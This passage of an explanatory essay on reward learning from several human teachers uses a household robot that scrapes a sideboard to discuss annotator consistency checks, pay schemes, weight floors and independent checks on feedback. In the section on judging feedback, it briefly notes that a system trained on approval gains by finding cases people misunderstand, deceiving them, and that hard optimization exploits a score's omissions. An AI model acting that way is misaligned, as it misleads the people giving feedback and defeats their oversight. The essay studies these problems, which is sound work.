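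A consistency check would also pass many people who shouldn't pass. An annotator who always picks the longer answer is consistent, and so is one who misunderstands the instructions the same way every time. The check could even rate the repetitive spammers in Fleisig and colleagues' study above honest people. Swapping the order of the answers would expose someone who always clicks on the first, but not someone who always picks the longer. An expert could notice both habits, but might also mark down annotators whose tastes differ from the expert's own.

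The researchers also ask how to base pay on such checks. A company can give a bonus to everyone above a certain rate of agreement, or raise pay steadily with the rate. In their model, as the number of checks n grows, both schemes get closer to the ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful each person is. The shortfall from that ideal shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) with a bonus and 1/n with steadily rising pay. Going from 100 checks to 400 would reduce the shortfall to about 44% of its original size with the bonus and to 25% with rising pay.

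People also learn from their pay what the company wants from them. Paying annotators for agreeing with an expert encourages them to guess the expert's opinion, and paying by trip time would encourage Ruth to stop mentioning the scratches. Paying for consistency gives her no reason to change her view, though it might tempt others to pick an easy rule and stick to it. Checking consistency avoids the original circle because it doesn't use the score, but it can't show which consistent person to follow.

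### Limits on weights

A designer who still wants to weight people automatically can limit the harm, for example by setting a floor above zero on each person's weight so that nobody's feedback disappears completely. In the two-teacher model with r = −0.5, the total that the software used had a correlation of 0.19 with what the household wanted, or 0.50 if it ignored Ruth. A floor of 0.25 would raise the correlation to 0.69, and the software would choose y, the fairly quick route that avoids the sideboard. With a floor of 0.1, it would still choose x.

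*Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) gives another reason to keep listening to people with low ratings. A teacher who never makes mistakes will choose the better of two options every time, whether it is slightly better or far better. One who sometimes confuses similar options might choose the better one 60% of the time, which suggests that the gap is small, so the less accurate teacher is often the more informative one to ask. The paper also proves that a learner will eventually find the true reward if every teacher does at least somewhat better than chance. But the proof assumes that the learner knows how accurate each teacher is and that all the teachers want the same thing, so it gives a stronger reason to keep listening to Ruth when she makes mistakes than when her values differ from other people's.

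The drawback of a floor is that careless and malicious people keep some influence too. In Policy Shaping, a floor of 0.55 on C would keep that influence small, because it would take seven people at the floor to outvote one with a C of 0.8. But Ruth would also need fifteen objections instead of three to keep the robot out of the dining room on most trips. The robot's reward would still omit scratches, so a floor protects her chance to object but doesn't correct the score.

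The second limit is to stop software from reversing anyone's feedback on its own. When a rating falls far below chance, the software should alert a person, who can find out why. If Ruth has mixed up the buttons, she will press "approve" when the robot drops a plate, and the designers can safely reverse her earlier answers. If she disapproves, as everyone else does, she probably does object to the scrapes.

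The third is to test competence only on questions of fact, such as whether the robot touched the sideboard, and not to use the results to decide how much anyone's opinion of scratches counts. This requires asking about facts and values separately, as Coyne recommends. When people don't share one standard, it may also require separate answers for different groups, as in *NUTMEG*.

### Can anything but feedback judge feedback?

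A general objection is that if human feedback is unreliable, designers need some way to tell which of it helps, but the only evidence about what people want comes from people. Any measure of helpfulness they write down is another score that will also leave something out, and a machine that optimizes that score hard enough will exploit the omission.

The objection is correct that every remedy relies on something that can itself be questioned. The repaired reward depends on the comparisons, the updated proxy depends on the expert, and the floor depends on whoever picked the number. But a check is independent if it relies on neither the person being checked nor the disputed score, so it can still come from people. Other members of the household can provide such a check, as can a camera that records contact with the sideboard. Ruth's own opinion after a month of slower trips is weaker evidence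 because it still comes from Ruth, but she might find that the delay bothers her more than the scratches did.

It also helps that people are more reliable about some things than others. They tend to be inconsistent about close calls, where a mistake usually does little harm, but almost everyone would object if a robot set fire to the kitchen. This assumes that they understand what the machine is doing. Training on approval rewards a system for finding the cases where they don't, and nobody has shown that helping people notice deception is always easier than deceiving them. One proposal is to have the machine pursue a fixed estimate of what people would say instead of the approval it receives. It would then gain nothing by changing their minds, but the estimate could still be wrong.

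How designers use a rating also matters. If the software uses Ruth's rating only to decide when to ask her a question, an error wastes a few minutes of someone's time. But the same error can permanently keep the scratches out of the reward if the software uses the rating to decide whether her answer counts.
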